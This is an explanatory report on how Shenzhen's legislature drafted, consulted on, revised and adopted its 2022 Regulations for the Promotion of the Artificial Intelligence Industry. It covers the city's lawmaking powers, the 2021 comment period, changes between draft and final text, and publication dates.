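# How Shenzhen drafted, consulted on and adopted its 2022 AI industry regulations

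## Shenzhen's power to legislate and its reasons for a law on AI

Shenzhen's Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry ("the Regulations") are a local law of 73 articles on how the southern Chinese city supports and oversees its AI companies and research. The Standing Committee of the city's legislature adopted them on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November 2022. Most of the articles concern research, computing infrastructure, public data and the use of AI in business and public services. One of the seven chapters covers ethics and supervision.

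Shenzhen is in Guangdong province, beside Hong Kong. Since about 1980 it has been a special economic zone, an area where the central government tries out economic policies before extending them elsewhere. That status gives the city a lawmaking power that most Chinese cities do not have, and Shenzhen adopted the Regulations under that power.

### The bodies involved

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress is the city's legislature. The Seventh Congress, which was in office when the AI law passed, opened its first session in May 2021 (Shenzhen Daily, *City sets goals for 2021-25*, 2021). The full Congress makes few laws itself. Under the city's rules on lawmaking (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2001), it handles "especially major matters" and its own procedures, and leaves other regulations to its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets through the year. The Standing Committee's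 leadership group, the "meeting of directors", decides what goes on the agenda, and the Legislative Affairs Committee reviews and rewrites drafts.

The city government, the executive body headed by the mayor, cannot pass a regulation of this kind, but it can propose one. So can the meeting of directors, a specialist committee of the Congress, or any five members of the Standing Committee acting together.

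The Bureau of Industry and Information Technology has the largest role of any government department under the law. Article 6 of the Chinese text, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), puts it in charge of carrying out, coordinating and supervising the development of the AI industry. Article 7 requires it to write the city's AI development plan. Article 65 gives it the daily work of a new municipal AI ethics committee, so the department that promotes the industry also supports the committee meant to oversee the industry's ethics.

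### What a special economic zone regulation may do

Shenzhen's legislature makes two kinds of local law. Its ordinary local regulations, like those of any other large Chinese city, must not conflict with national laws, the central government's administrative regulations or Guangdong's provincial regulations, and the provincial Standing Committee has to approve them. Its special economic zone regulations rest on a separate power, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, delegated to Shenzhen by a special decision. The city's lawmaking rules cite that decision in their first article.

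A zone regulation has to meet a looser test. It must abide by the Constitution and the "basic principles" of national laws and administrative regulations, but it can differ from individual provisions of those laws and regulations. The 2001 rules reserve this form for carrying out special policies that the state has granted to the zone and for trying out new systems, industrial upgrading or opening to foreign countries ahead of other places. The provincial approval requirement mentions only ordinary local regulations.

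It is less clear how far the departure may go. Under a consultation draft of the city government's working rules, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government's *深圳市人民政府立法工作规程（试行）*, drafters of zone regulations were to make use of "innovation and adaptation". Adaptation (变通) is the Chinese legal term for varying a higher law to suit a locality. Under the version adopted in February 2019, available in English from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government (2021), nothing the government drafts may violate "the prohibitive provisions" of national laws and administrative regulations. It is therefore safer for a city drafter to vary how something is done than to permit something that national law forbids.

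Article 1 of the Regulations reflects Shenzhen's power to legislate as a special economic zone. In the Chinese text, the Standing Committee made the law according to "the basic principles of" (基本原则) relevant laws and administrative regulations, in light of the zone's actual conditions. Most foreign readers use an English version from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). It omits "the basic principles of", so the law follows "relevant laws and administrative regulations". The missing words mark the law as a zone regulation, and someone reading only the English would suppose that Shenzhen had bound itself to every national provision. The city's Justice Bureau kept the phrase in its English version of a companion law from the same sitting, the Shenzhen Municipal People's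 Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Digital Economy Industry* (2024).

The Standing Committee made fairly modest use of this freedom in the Regulations. The boldest permission is probably Article 44, which lets companies test low-risk AI products that meet advanced international standards when no national or local standard exists yet. This mostly fills a gap rather than overriding an existing rule. The Standing Committee stayed within national law on penalties. Article 72 lists forbidden conduct, then refers violations to the Civil Code and the national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection.

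### From annual plan to publication

A Shenzhen regulation normally begins as an entry in an annual plan. The Standing Committee and the city government each have one.

The Standing Committee's method for drawing up its legislative plan dates from 2014. Its general office attached the text of the method to a public call for proposals, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *关于向社会公开征集深圳市人大常委会2020年度立法项目建议的公告* (2019). Eleven groups may submit proposals, including Congress deputies, the public, government departments and companies in key fields. The Legislative Affairs Committee sorts the proposals and discusses them with the other committees and the government's lawyers. The meeting of directors discusses the result, and the Standing Committee's Communist Party group then sends it to the city's Party committee for approval. The meeting of directors adopts and publishes the plan only after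 this approval, which comes before the legislature takes up any new item in the plan.

Within the municipal government, the 2019 working rules make a legislative office responsible for planning the next year's legislation. The official English translation calls this office "the legislature of the municipal government", which could be confused with the Congress. The office collects suggestions by the end of September, then sorts projects into those ready for decision, those in preparation and those that need more research. The draft plan must name who is responsible for drafting each one. The office should reject a proposal if existing laws and policies can solve the problem.

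The responsible drafter consults other departments and, where a draft would greatly affect companies, hears from representative firms and trade associations. For a highly technical subject, it may commission a university or research institute to write the text. Under the rules, drafters should not repeat national legislation, and they may state principles about money but not amounts or proportions. In keeping with this, Article 19 of the AI law directs the finance department to spend more on science and technology but gives no figure.

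The legislative office then publishes the draft for comment, generally for at least 30 days, or at least 15 for a regulation in special circumstances. It must later report on its website which public comments it adopted. After a government meeting approves the draft, the mayor signs it as a formal proposal and it goes to the Standing Committee.

Under the 2001 rules, the Standing Committee generally reviews a draft three times, or fewer if there is little disagreement. At the first review, the proposer explains the draft. A specialist committee or office then revises it and explains the changes at the second, and the Legislative Affairs Committee reworks the whole text for the third. Two reviews are enough if the meeting of directors so decides and the parties hold "comparatively identical opinions". The Legislative Affairs Committee then takes over the text straight after the first review.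 One review is enough for a partial amendment that nobody disputes. The Standing Committee had revised the lawmaking rules by September 2019, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.34, 2019)* (2019), so the version in force when it considered the AI law may have set a different number of reviews.

Public comment can also take place at this later stage. It is optional under the 2001 text, which lets the meeting of directors publish the draft of an important regulation in newspapers or online. According to the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *关于《深圳经济特区绿色金融条例（征求意见稿）》的说明*, for example, one of the Standing Committee's own working offices organised the drafting of Shenzhen's green finance law, the Standing Committee held a first review, several offices revised the text together, and a comment draft followed. The AI law's public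 comment period also came after the draft had reached the legislature. People who comment at that point are responding to a text that legislators have already begun to debate.

A regulation passes by a simple majority of all Standing Committee members. Until an hour before the vote, a member with four supporters can propose a written change to an article. If a draft is shelved for two years because of serious disagreement, the Standing Committee stops considering it. A regulation that passes appears in a numbered public announcement that gives the date it takes effect.

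### The mandate from Beijing and the city's own plans

In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for pilot reforms in Shenzhen running to 2025. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils plan to pilot reforms in Shenzhen* (2020), says of lawmaking only that the city was to "explore legislation in emerging areas". The plan's annex, the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council's *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单*, mentions AI by name. It lists 40 matters on which the central authorities gave Shenzhen more discretion. Item 21 widens the city's "legislative space" and grants it the right to go first in AI, driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, healthcare, information services and personal bankruptcy.

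Shenzhen already had zone legislative power before Item 21, and the item's heading refers to supporting the city in making full use of it. The centre added political backing, a list of subjects on which it wanted experiments, and a timetable. The plan called for institutional results by 2022 that other places could copy, and the Standing Committee passed the AI law in August of that year.

The city responded with a lot of legislation. A 2021 account on Shenzhen Government Online counts 15 new laws and regulations and seven revised ones over the preceding year, and presents them partly as experience for national lawmakers to draw on. Guo reported in the South China Morning Post that the Standing Committee reviewed 18 drafts in a single week in mid-2021, including one on AI.

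The AI law's place in the city's legislative planning is harder to establish. The government issued its 2021 legislative work plan in March 2021, as that year's document No. 15. Shenzhen Government Online's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.13, 2021)* (2021) gives the plan's title but not its projects, so it does not show whether the plan included the AI law or which department, if any, was to draft it. Even if the plan omitted the law, a committee of the Congress could have started the bill, as happened with green finance.

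China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, from Dezan Shira & Associates, a firm that advises foreign investors, gives a more direct sign that the law was a priority. It reports that the law was on a list of 222 key tasks for Shenzhen in 2021 and, citing a city news release, that it was a key legislative project alongside a law on the cell and gene industry. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with the central list, which includes both AI and biomedicine.

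### The case for legislating

Anyone who proposes a regulation in Shenzhen must give the Standing Committee an explanation along with the draft. The city government's working rules also require it to state why a law it proposes is necessary and what problems the law should solve. The aims of the AI law, set out in Article 1 of the Regulations, are to promote high-quality development of the industry, spread AI through the economy and society, and keep the industry's growth orderly.

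National policy was one reason for the law. Beijing already had a Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan and, according to China Briefing, wanted the AI industry to bring in 1 trillion yuan (about $155 billion) a year by 2030, and related industries ten times that. In Item 21, the central government also invited Shenzhen in particular to legislate on AI. That invitation, together with a deadline for results, gave the city good reason to produce a law whatever the state of its local industry.

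The local industry was strong. Shenzhen had more than 1,300 AI-related companies, the second-highest number in China, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). Tencent, Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI all have their headquarters there. These companies had grown without a promotion law, but the government controls some of what AI firms need, including public data, hospitals and city departments willing to try their products, and a lawful way to test products for which no standard exists. The Regulations have articles on each of these needs, which a subsidy programme alone could not have met.

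The remaining reason was the need to govern AI, for which China had no general national law. When the draft reached the Standing Committee in June 2021, the national legislature had not yet passed even the Personal Information Protection Law. Officials who wanted to treat a medical imaging system differently from a shopping recommendation had no AI statute to work from. The Regulations provide for graded supervision, in which the strictness of oversight depends on an application's risk, setting and reach. Article 66 calls for advance assessment of high-risk applications, and for advance disclosure and later tracking of medium- and low-risk ones.

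This last reason takes up much less of the law than the other two. The governance chapter has ten of the 73 articles, and Article 66 leaves the detailed rules on graded supervision to measures that the city government was to write later.

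## The 2021 draft and the public comment period

The AI law reached Shenzhen's legislature on 28 June 2021. On 14 July the Standing Committee published a draft and accepted public comments until 30 July. Contemporary accounts agree on these dates, but none identifies who wrote the draft or describes the comments.

### Who wrote the draft

The first reports drew on an announcement by the Congress. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a bulletin from a regulatory news service, dates the announcement to 29 June and reports that the draft had gone to the Standing Committee for deliberation, but not who sent it. Deng, in *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*, quotes a statement on the Congress's website and also does not name a drafter. China Briefing attributes the submission to "Shenzhen policymakers", a term that could mean the city government or a committee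 of the Congress. The CSET translation of the adopted law lists the Standing Committee, which issued the law, as author, but someone else may have drafted it.

The draft could have come from the city government or, equally, from inside the Congress, as the green finance law did. When a law comes from the government, a department normally writes the text and the city's Justice Bureau reviews it. In 2025, for example, the city's small business bureau drafted a law on small businesses, and the Justice Bureau revised the draft and published it for comment. For an AI law, the obvious department would have been the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, which the Regulations later put in charge of the industry.

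The best place to look for the draft's origin is the official notice that opened the comment period, because such notices often give it. When the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress consulted on a business environment law in August 2020, its notice began by stating that an executive meeting of the city government had approved the draft. Its August 2025 notice on a law for the Hetao technology zone, beside the Hong Kong border, states that the Standing Committee organised the drafting itself. DataGuidance's summary of the AI notice does not give the draft's origin.

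It is also unclear whether a city department consulted the public on the AI law before June 2021, as no notice of such a consultation has been found. Other Shenzhen drafts of the time did have an early round of public consultation. The city's rules for driverless cars were opened for public feedback in March 2021, according to Caixin's *South China City Shenzhen Gets Ready to Give Self-Driving Cars Their Own Plates* (2021), and the Standing Committee held its first review of them on 27 May. The Justice Bureau took comments on a social credit law until 9 August 2021, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 498/2021* (2021).

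An open consultation before June looks unlikely. China Briefing reported after the submission that policymakers had not yet made the full draft public, which would be odd to write if a department had put it online a few months before. Officials may still have asked particular companies for their views in private.

If there was no earlier round of consultation, the draft is slightly more likely to have come from within the Congress, because the Shenzhen Municipal People's Government has to consult the public on its own drafts before it submits them. But a department could have held a short consultation that nobody outside Shenzhen reported, so the record does not show who wrote the draft or whether the June text was the first version outsiders saw.

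### What the draft proposed in June

The AI draft was reviewed during the crowded week that Guo described, so its first review came on the day it was submitted or within days. With 18 drafts to review, members probably had little time for each. In a statement quoted by Deng, the Congress said the draft would "play a leading role as a pilot project" in exploring national AI legislation.

Much of the draft concerned getting AI products into use. According to DataGuidance, it shortened both the chain of approvals that a product or service needed before entering the market and the time they took. It also set up a system for managing the risks of new technologies and supported trials of low-risk products. DataGuidance does not specify which approvals were covered, which makes it harder to judge how bold the proposal was. Even with zone legislative power, a city can speed up its own procedures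 more easily than it can change approvals required by national law.

The proposal for medical AI was more specific. Hospitals and other medical institutions were to design simpler internal reviews so that they could approve tests of AI products faster. According to China Briefing, the draft encouraged this but did not require it, and institutions could test only low-risk products, in a limited manner. The simpler reviews concerned a hospital's decision to try out a product and would not have replaced a regulator's decision that the product is fit for sale.

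The draft also offered companies better access to public data, provided that they complied with the law and kept the risks manageable. Government departments and state-owned companies would have to take the lead in using AI and give AI products priority in procurement. For a young company, an early contract with a city department may be worth more than a grant, since it brings both income and a working example to show other buyers. The draft encouraged universities to set up interdisciplinary AI courses and laboratories, and it called for flexible pay for researchers.

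The provisions on statistics received less press attention, but the rest of the law partly depended on them, because the city had to decide which companies belonged to the AI industry in order to support it and measure its growth. The draft counted AI software and hardware, system applications and integrated services as core industries, and also included the use of AI in other fields. The city was then to write classification standards and a catalogue, carry out surveys and monitor the results.

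Finally, the city government was to set up a committee to guide and coordinate work on AI ethics. According to DataGuidance's summary, the Congress described this as part of balancing the promotion of innovation with "adhering to the bottom line", a phrase Chinese officials often use for limits that nobody may cross.

All of this was still a proposal, which some English-language coverage obscured. Synced's *Shenzhen Rolls Out China's First General AI Regulation* reported that Shenzhen "promulgated the draft" on 28 June. To promulgate a law is to publish it officially after the legislature has passed it. On 28 June the Standing Committee had only received the text, and it did not vote on the law for another 14 months. Synced also wrote that the city government had "decided to set up" an ethics council, but the draft only contained an article that would require one. China Briefing's headline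 similarly says that Shenzhen "releases" the regulations, although the article describes them as not yet final. Anyone who relies on these reports for a timeline will date the law to the wrong year and may cite a proposal as law.

### The comment round of July 2021

The Standing Committee ran the consultation. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says the committee released the draft on 14 July. DataGuidance's second bulletin headed *Shenzhen* (2021) names the Congress as a whole, which is consistent because the committee is part of it. The Congress published the draft and a press release, both only in Chinese, and accepted comments by email until 30 July.

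The consultation was routine for the Standing Committee. In the same week, its general office was also consulting on a production safety law, with comments going to the office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 499/2021* (2021). For the business environment law in 2020, it had published the draft and an explanation on three websites, including a local news organisation's. DataGuidance mentions no explanation alongside the AI draft. If there was none, people had to work out the purpose of each article from its wording.

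The comment deadline fell 16 days after publication. The city government must normally allow at least 30 days for comments on its own drafts, or 15 in special circumstances. A proposed amendment to another set of government procedures also sets 30 days as the norm, but would let officials allow as few as five working days only if they explained why in the notice. None of these rules binds the legislature, so the fairer comparison is with other consultations that the Standing Committee ran.

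The closest case is the city's data law. Mok (2021), in *Shenzhen Special Economic Zone, Data Regulations (Draft for Comments)*, says the draft was issued on 31 May 2021, and Shen reports in the South China Morning Post that the legislature took feedback until 15 June. The table compares both laws with three others.

| Draft law | Body that consulted | Comment period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business environment | Standing Committee | 5 to 26 August 2020 | 21 |
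| Data | Standing Committee | 31 May to 15 June 2021 | 15 |
| AI industry | Standing Committee | 14 to 30 July 2021 | 16 |
| Small businesses | Justice Bureau | 23 January to 26 February 2025 | 34 |
| Hetao technology zone | Standing Committee | 26 August to 27 September 2025 | 32 |

The figure for the business environment law may be too high. The notice is dated 5 August, but its web address contains the date 12 August. If it went online on 12 August, the public had only two weeks to comment. Either way, 16 days was an ordinary comment period for the Standing Committee in 2020 and 2021. The public had twice as long to comment on the Hetao law in 2025, but one later case is not enough to show that the practice has changed.

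A large company with a legal department can answer a draft law in 16 days, but that is harder for a trade association that has to consult its members first or a foreign company that needs a translation. China Justice Observer published its English summary on 14 August, two weeks after the deadline.

The driverless car rules had an earlier round of comments, and officials revised the draft in response before legislators first reviewed it. Comments on the AI law could affect only versions written after legislators' first review.

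### The definition, scope and ethical risks in the comment draft

The comment draft defined AI by what it does. In China Justice Observer's translation, AI covers the theories, methods, technologies and applications that "simulate, extend and expand human intelligence". It does so through computers, or devices that computers control, which analyse outside data, perceive their environment, acquire knowledge and draw inferences. The definition names no particular technique, such as neural networks, so the city would not have to amend it whenever the technology changed. But its boundaries are vague. Much ordinary software analyses outside data and draws some inference from it, and the definition gives no threshold at which this becomes AI. The law mostly offers support, where an over-broad definition mainly risks wasting money, but the vagueness is a bigger problem in the articles that impose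 duties.

The draft also applied broadly, covering both AI research in the city and the use of AI to provide products and services. This meant it covered more than the companies that build AI systems. For example, it would have covered a bank that used another company's model to answer its customers.

The draft required the city government's supervision to be "inclusive and prudent", a stock phrase in Chinese policy for giving new kinds of business room to develop before regulators step in. Officials were to write rules and standards suited to AI. The draft's principles for the industry included fairness and justice, tolerance and sharing, and respect for privacy.

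The duties on ethics were more concrete. AI companies had to make compliance with ethical norms part of their professional standards, and to teach staff about ethical risks both when they joined and during later training. Any organisation or individual engaged in AI research or application had to understand what the draft called "ethical safety risks" and assess them. DataGuidance lists five:

- The behaviour and influence of an AI system go beyond the range that people have predetermined, understand and can control, with a negative effect on social values or in other ways.
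- People use AI unreasonably, including by abusing or misusing it.
- AI infringes or harms citizens' basic rights, including those concerning their person, property and privacy.
- Judgments about a specific group undermine fairness and justice, and so harm the rights of its members.
- AI products and services damage social trust and social values.

Four of these would be familiar from most AI ethics documents of the period. The item on behaviour beyond a predetermined, understood and controllable range is more unusual in a municipal law on industrial promotion. It covers systems that go wrong without being misused. It also appears to set three conditions, so a developer who could switch off a system but did not understand its behaviour would still have a risk to assess. Applied strictly, this would cover most large neural networks, because their developers cannot fully explain how the networks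 produce their outputs.

DataGuidance's summary mentions no obligation to file the assessment with a regulator, no standard for carrying it out and no penalty for skipping it. If the draft had none of these, a company could have met the duty with a short internal memo. DataGuidance's June bulletin emphasizes approvals and statistics, while its July bulletin emphasizes ethics. The Standing Committee did not necessarily rewrite the draft in between, since each bulletin covers only part of a long text.

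### What happened to the comments

No count or summary of the comments on the AI draft has been found, nor any reply to them. This absence is not in itself suspicious, because the city government's duty to report which comments it adopted does not extend to the legislature. In the 2020 notice on the business environment law, the Standing Committee promised only that its offices would carefully study and absorb the comments.

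After the 2025 consultation on the small business law, the Justice Bureau posted a table of the four comments it had received, with its response. One person proposed an interest subsidy for large companies that pay small suppliers in full within five days of accepting the goods. The bureau answered that such details belonged in policy, not legislation. Another person wanted to replace the term "social capital" with "social funds", partly to avoid an association with capitalism. The table shows who asked for what and, at least for the subsidy, why the drafters declined. It also shows that a public consultation in Shenzhen does not necessarily attract many comments.

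Comparing the comment draft of the AI law with the Regulations shows what changed, but not who wanted the changes. A new article might have come from a company's email, a city department or a member of the Standing Committee. Companies may also have influenced the articles that didn't change, by getting what they wanted before the draft reached the legislature. Tencent and Huawei had obvious reasons to take an interest in the law, but there is no public evidence of what either asked for.

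The press reports on the AI draft in June and July 2021 relay what the Congress announced and what the draft contained, but include no objections from legislators, companies or residents. By contrast, Caixin's *Shenzhen May Soon Allow Mostly Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes the first review of the driverless car rules, at which some legislators raised safety concerns and asked for "prudent innovation" in road tests. Some also pointed out that the draft lacked detailed provisions on exemptions for new technology.

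The Standing Committee voted on the AI draft 13 months after comments closed, which gave it time to consider them. It adopted the data law only about two weeks after comments on that draft closed.

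## The second review, the changes and the vote

The Standing Committee reviewed the AI draft again on 29 August 2021, a month after the comment period closed, and adopted the law on 30 August 2022. Officials published very little about the draft between the two dates.

### The review of August 2021

Legislators reviewed at least two drafts that Sunday, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City reviews digital economy regulations* (2021). One was the digital economy law. The newspaper describes the other as a draft "on establishing graded supervision mechanism over artificial intelligence". Its contents match Article 66 of the Regulations, including the advance assessment of high-risk applications and the lighter procedure for the rest, though the newspaper's description makes it sound like a separate law on oversight.

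This was almost certainly the second review of the same draft, although the newspaper does not specify which review it was. The first review took place around 28 June and the public could comment until 30 July, so another review in between is unlikely.

Graded supervision was probably in the draft before August. In *Artificial intelligence in a digital age in China*, a briefing for company lawyers, Lin, Xing and colleagues describe a Shenzhen draft then under consultation that already based supervision on risk level, application scenario and scope of impact. They do not date the draft, but it was probably the one released in July, in the only known consultation on the AI law. They wrote after the national legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021 and before new rules on vehicle data took effect that October.

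The text that legislators considered in August also proposed that the Standing Committee authorise the city government to write the detailed rules on graded supervision, based on how AI developed and how people used it. Lin and colleagues mention neither this proposal nor the separate procedures for high-risk applications. Officials may have added both after the comment period, or Lin and colleagues may have left them out of their briefing, which gives the Shenzhen draft only a few paragraphs.

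The authorisation was practical because the city government can revise its own measures without asking the legislature for a new law. But it meant that legislators would not set the threshold for high risk, which is what a company most needs to know.

No report of another review before the final session has turned up. Drafts normally go through three reviews, so the Standing Committee may have held the third in late August 2022, just before adopting the law.

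There is also no sign of a second comment draft of the AI law, so the public could apparently comment only on the July 2021 text, before the second review. Shenzhen sometimes publishes more than one version of a law. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the city government issued a first draft of the data law in December 2020, and the Standing Committee released a second in May 2021. In August 2025, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress published a comment draft of the Hetao technology zone law that took account of two earlier reviews.

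### The year before the vote

Two other Shenzhen laws on new technology took about as long. Caixin's *Shenzhen Pushes Forward Legislation on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reported that the Standing Committee had held its second review of the rules on connected vehicles, which include driverless cars, on 28 June 2021. Caixin expected the rules to become law after a third review in August. The Standing Committee did not adopt them until 23 June 2022, almost a year after the second review, according to the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected* (2024).

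Legislators reviewed the digital economy law and the AI law on the same day, 29 August 2021. The Standing Committee also adopted both at the same session, according to the official translation on the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's website.

The vehicle and digital economy laws also waited about a year, which suggests that the delay had little to do with anything specific to the AI draft, such as a dispute over medical AI or the ethics committee.

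A shortage of staff time is one possible cause. The Bureau of Industry and Information Technology has a leading role under both the AI law and the digital economy law, and the vehicle draft made it responsible for deciding on exemptions for new technology. If its officials had to help revise all three texts, work on one could have held up the others. The Standing Committee was also busy, reviewing 18 drafts in one week in mid-2021.

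Changes in national law are another possibility. China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, soon after the national legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law. All three Shenzhen laws deal with data, so drafters had reason to check them against the new national rules. However, the Standing Committee did not always wait for national legislation. It had adopted the city's own data law in mid-2021, before the national law on personal information passed.

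The long wait after the second review may also have been normal for a Shenzhen law with no urgent deadline. The Standing Committee reviewed the Hetao law in December 2023 and again in August 2024, then took another year to publish a comment draft.

The Standing Committee had earlier opportunities to vote. It met about once every six weeks, and the session that adopted the AI law was its 11th under the Congress that took office in May 2021. The central government's reform plan called for results by 2022, which may help explain why the Standing Committee passed all three laws within ten weeks that summer. But the official explanation of the AI law includes reasons for having the law and none for the delay, so the cause of the delay remains unknown.

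### What changed between the draft and the law

The full text of the Regulations is public, but English-language accounts of the 2021 draft only summarise it. Deletions are therefore easier to establish than additions, because a summary may omit an article that was in the draft. The table compares the provisions that the accounts describe in enough detail. The entries on medical AI and low-risk trials come from reports on the June draft, and the others come from accounts of the draft under consultation.

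| Provision | 2021 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (Article 2) | Theories, methods, technologies and applications that simulate, extend and expand human intelligence, partly by analysing outside data | The simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers or equipment they control |
| Low-risk trials (Article 44) | Supports trials, including limited tests in hospitals | Allows trials under several conditions, with exceptions for security, the public interest and personal safety |
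| Medical AI (Article 46) | Encourages hospitals to create simpler reviews and approve tests faster | Encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethical reviews and to use AI products |
| Graded supervision (Article 66) | Bases supervision on risk, setting and reach | Keeps these criteria, sets separate procedures for high-risk and other applications, and leaves details to the city government |
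| Ethical risk assessment (Article 72) | Requires an assessment of risks that include five listed types | Requires an assessment of possible harm to four kinds of interest |

**Definition and scope.** The adopted definition is shorter than the draft's. It covers something computers do, without the draft's theories and methods, and no longer mentions analysing outside data. It does not distinguish AI from ordinary software any more clearly. The official explanation, which CSET translated along with the law, traces the wording to the national AI development plan, a Guangdong provincial plan and national guidelines on AI ethics risks, among other documents. The drafters may have shortened the definition to bring it closer to those documents, but the explanation does not mention the earlier wording.

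The adopted text replaces the draft's broad article on scope with a definition of the AI industry in Article 3, and specifies whom each duty covers. Article 69, on staff training and professional standards, applies only to "AI enterprises", while Article 72, on risk assessment, applies to anyone engaged in AI research or application. A bank that uses another company's model to answer customers would probably have to carry out the risk assessment but not the training.

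The Standing Committee deleted the draft's fast-track review for medical AI, among other proposals, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub*. The newspaper adds that the final law "simply encourages" local medical institutions to adopt AI products. That summary omits the first half of Article 46, which encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethical reviews of clinical trials for medical devices. A company testing a diagnostic system at five hospitals might then need only one review.

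Article 46 also lets companies use inspection reports from outside agencies when registering a medical device, if the national accreditation and medical products authorities recognise the agency. The Standing Committee gave up a quicker internal decision by the hospital but kept some help for companies going through formal clinical trials. Neither the newspaper nor the official explanation gives a reason for the change, though concern for patients or for the authority of national regulators could explain it.

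**Low-risk trials and approvals.** Article 44 allows trials of low-risk products in any field except those that involve national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety. The last exclusion could rule out many medical products, even though the June draft had specifically provided for limited tests in hospitals. The Regulations do not define "low-risk", so Article 44 also depends on measures that the city government was to write under Article 66.

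The June draft would also have shortened approvals for AI products in general, but the Regulations have no such article. The Regulations also drop the priority for AI products in public procurement. Article 38 requires public bodies to take the lead in using AI but does not require them to favour it when they buy. Article 48 may help explain the change, since it requires the city's industrial policies to comply with international trade norms and maintain fair competition. A purchasing preference could have conflicted with both requirements.

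The comment draft required organisations and individuals to understand and assess ethical risks, and it listed five, including AI behaviour beyond what people understand and can control. Article 72 drops this list and requires an assessment of possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order, and personal rights and interests.

The change matters most for systems that their developers do not fully understand. Under the draft, this lack of understanding could itself have been a risk to assess. Under Article 72, the assessment starts from possible harm, so a company could treat an opaque song recommender as harmless. "Security and controllability" remains among the law's governance principles but does not set out anything for a company to assess. Article 71 requires providers to explain their algorithms in terms the public can easily understand, but only for public decision-making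 and for commercial uses that involve the public interest.

Article 72 also forbids companies from discriminating against users by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religious belief, and from using algorithms to set unfair prices based on customers' habits and ability to pay. DataGuidance's summary of the comment draft does not mention these prohibitions, so they may have been added after that draft.

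**The ethics committee.** In the draft that Lin and colleagues describe, the municipal ethics committee would have detected and decided cases with serious social effects, such as algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and data monopolies. Under Article 65, the committee studies problems, publishes guidance, and assesses and supervises how AI companies follow ethical norms. The article gives it no express power to decide cases, so its role is smaller than in the draft and closer to that of an advisory body than a tribunal.

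The same draft proposed a trial of free data flows for AI applications across the Greater Bay Area, which links Hong Kong and Macau with nearby cities in Guangdong. The Regulations contain no such trial. National law is a plausible reason, because the Personal Information Protection Law regulates the transfer of personal data across borders, and a city would have had difficulty promising free movement without the central government's agreement.

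Article 66 sets out graded supervision in three paragraphs. The first directs the city government and its departments to supervise AI applications differently according to their risk level, setting and scope of influence. The second requires "ex-ante assessment and risk warning" for high-risk applications, and advance disclosure and later tracking for low- and moderate-risk ones. The third directs the city government to write separate measures on how graded supervision will work.

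The article closely follows what legislators considered in August 2021. It does not specify who carries out the assessment, what a company must disclose or to whom, or whether a high-risk application needs permission before launch. It also sets no deadline for the measures. Article 10, on "inclusive and prudent" supervision, now also refers to graded supervision. China Justice Observer's account of the comment draft omits this reference, so the Standing Committee may have added it to link the two articles.

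The official explanation describes the overall aim as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". It mentions companies' views only on official statistics. Companies and industry organisations generally saw the lack of a system for counting and monitoring the AI industry as an urgent problem, and Article 9 provides for such a system. The June draft already had similar provisions, so companies may have raised the problem with officials before the public consultation began.

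### The vote, publication and entry into force

The Standing Committee adopted the Regulations at its 11th session on 30 August 2022. Neither the official announcement nor the press reports give a vote count, so it is not known whether anyone voted against the law or abstained.

Five dates appear in accounts of what followed, and each is useful for a different purpose.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Question it answers |
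|---|---|---|
| 30 August | The Standing Committee adopts the Regulations | When did the law pass? |
| 5 September | The Standing Committee dates and signs announcement No. 64 | What is the official date of publication? |
| 8 or 9 September | The Congress puts the news and text on its website | When did the law appear online? |
| 30 September | The city government prints the law in its gazette | Where is the printed official text? |
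| 1 November | The Regulations take effect | From when do the duties apply? |

The two September website dates may refer to different pages. DataGuidance says the Congress announced on 8 September that it had passed the law, and links to a press release. CSET gives 9 September for the legal text, which the Congress posted in the laws section of its website. Newspapers had reported the law's contents before either date. Shenzhen Daily summarised the law on 7 September, citing a report in Shenzhen Special Zone Daily from the day before.

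The official explanation may have come out earlier still. The South China Morning Post quotes a statement that the city issued "on Monday" and that closely matches the explanation's wording. That Monday could have been 5 September, although it could also have been 12 September.

The gazette came out a month after the vote, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.34, 2022)* (2022). This was a normal interval. The vehicle law appeared there on 18 July, 25 days after its adoption, as Shenzhen Government Online's *Gazette of the People's Government of SZ Municipality (No.26, 2022)* (2022) shows. The English gazette's contents page calls the AI law an "Ordinance" instead of "Regulations".

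Databases can confuse these dates. AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the law as "proposed" on 5 September and "enacted" on 1 November. But the draft had been before the legislature since June 2021, and the Standing Committee had passed it by 5 September 2022. A researcher using AGORA's dates would calculate that Shenzhen took eight weeks to make the law instead of 14 months.

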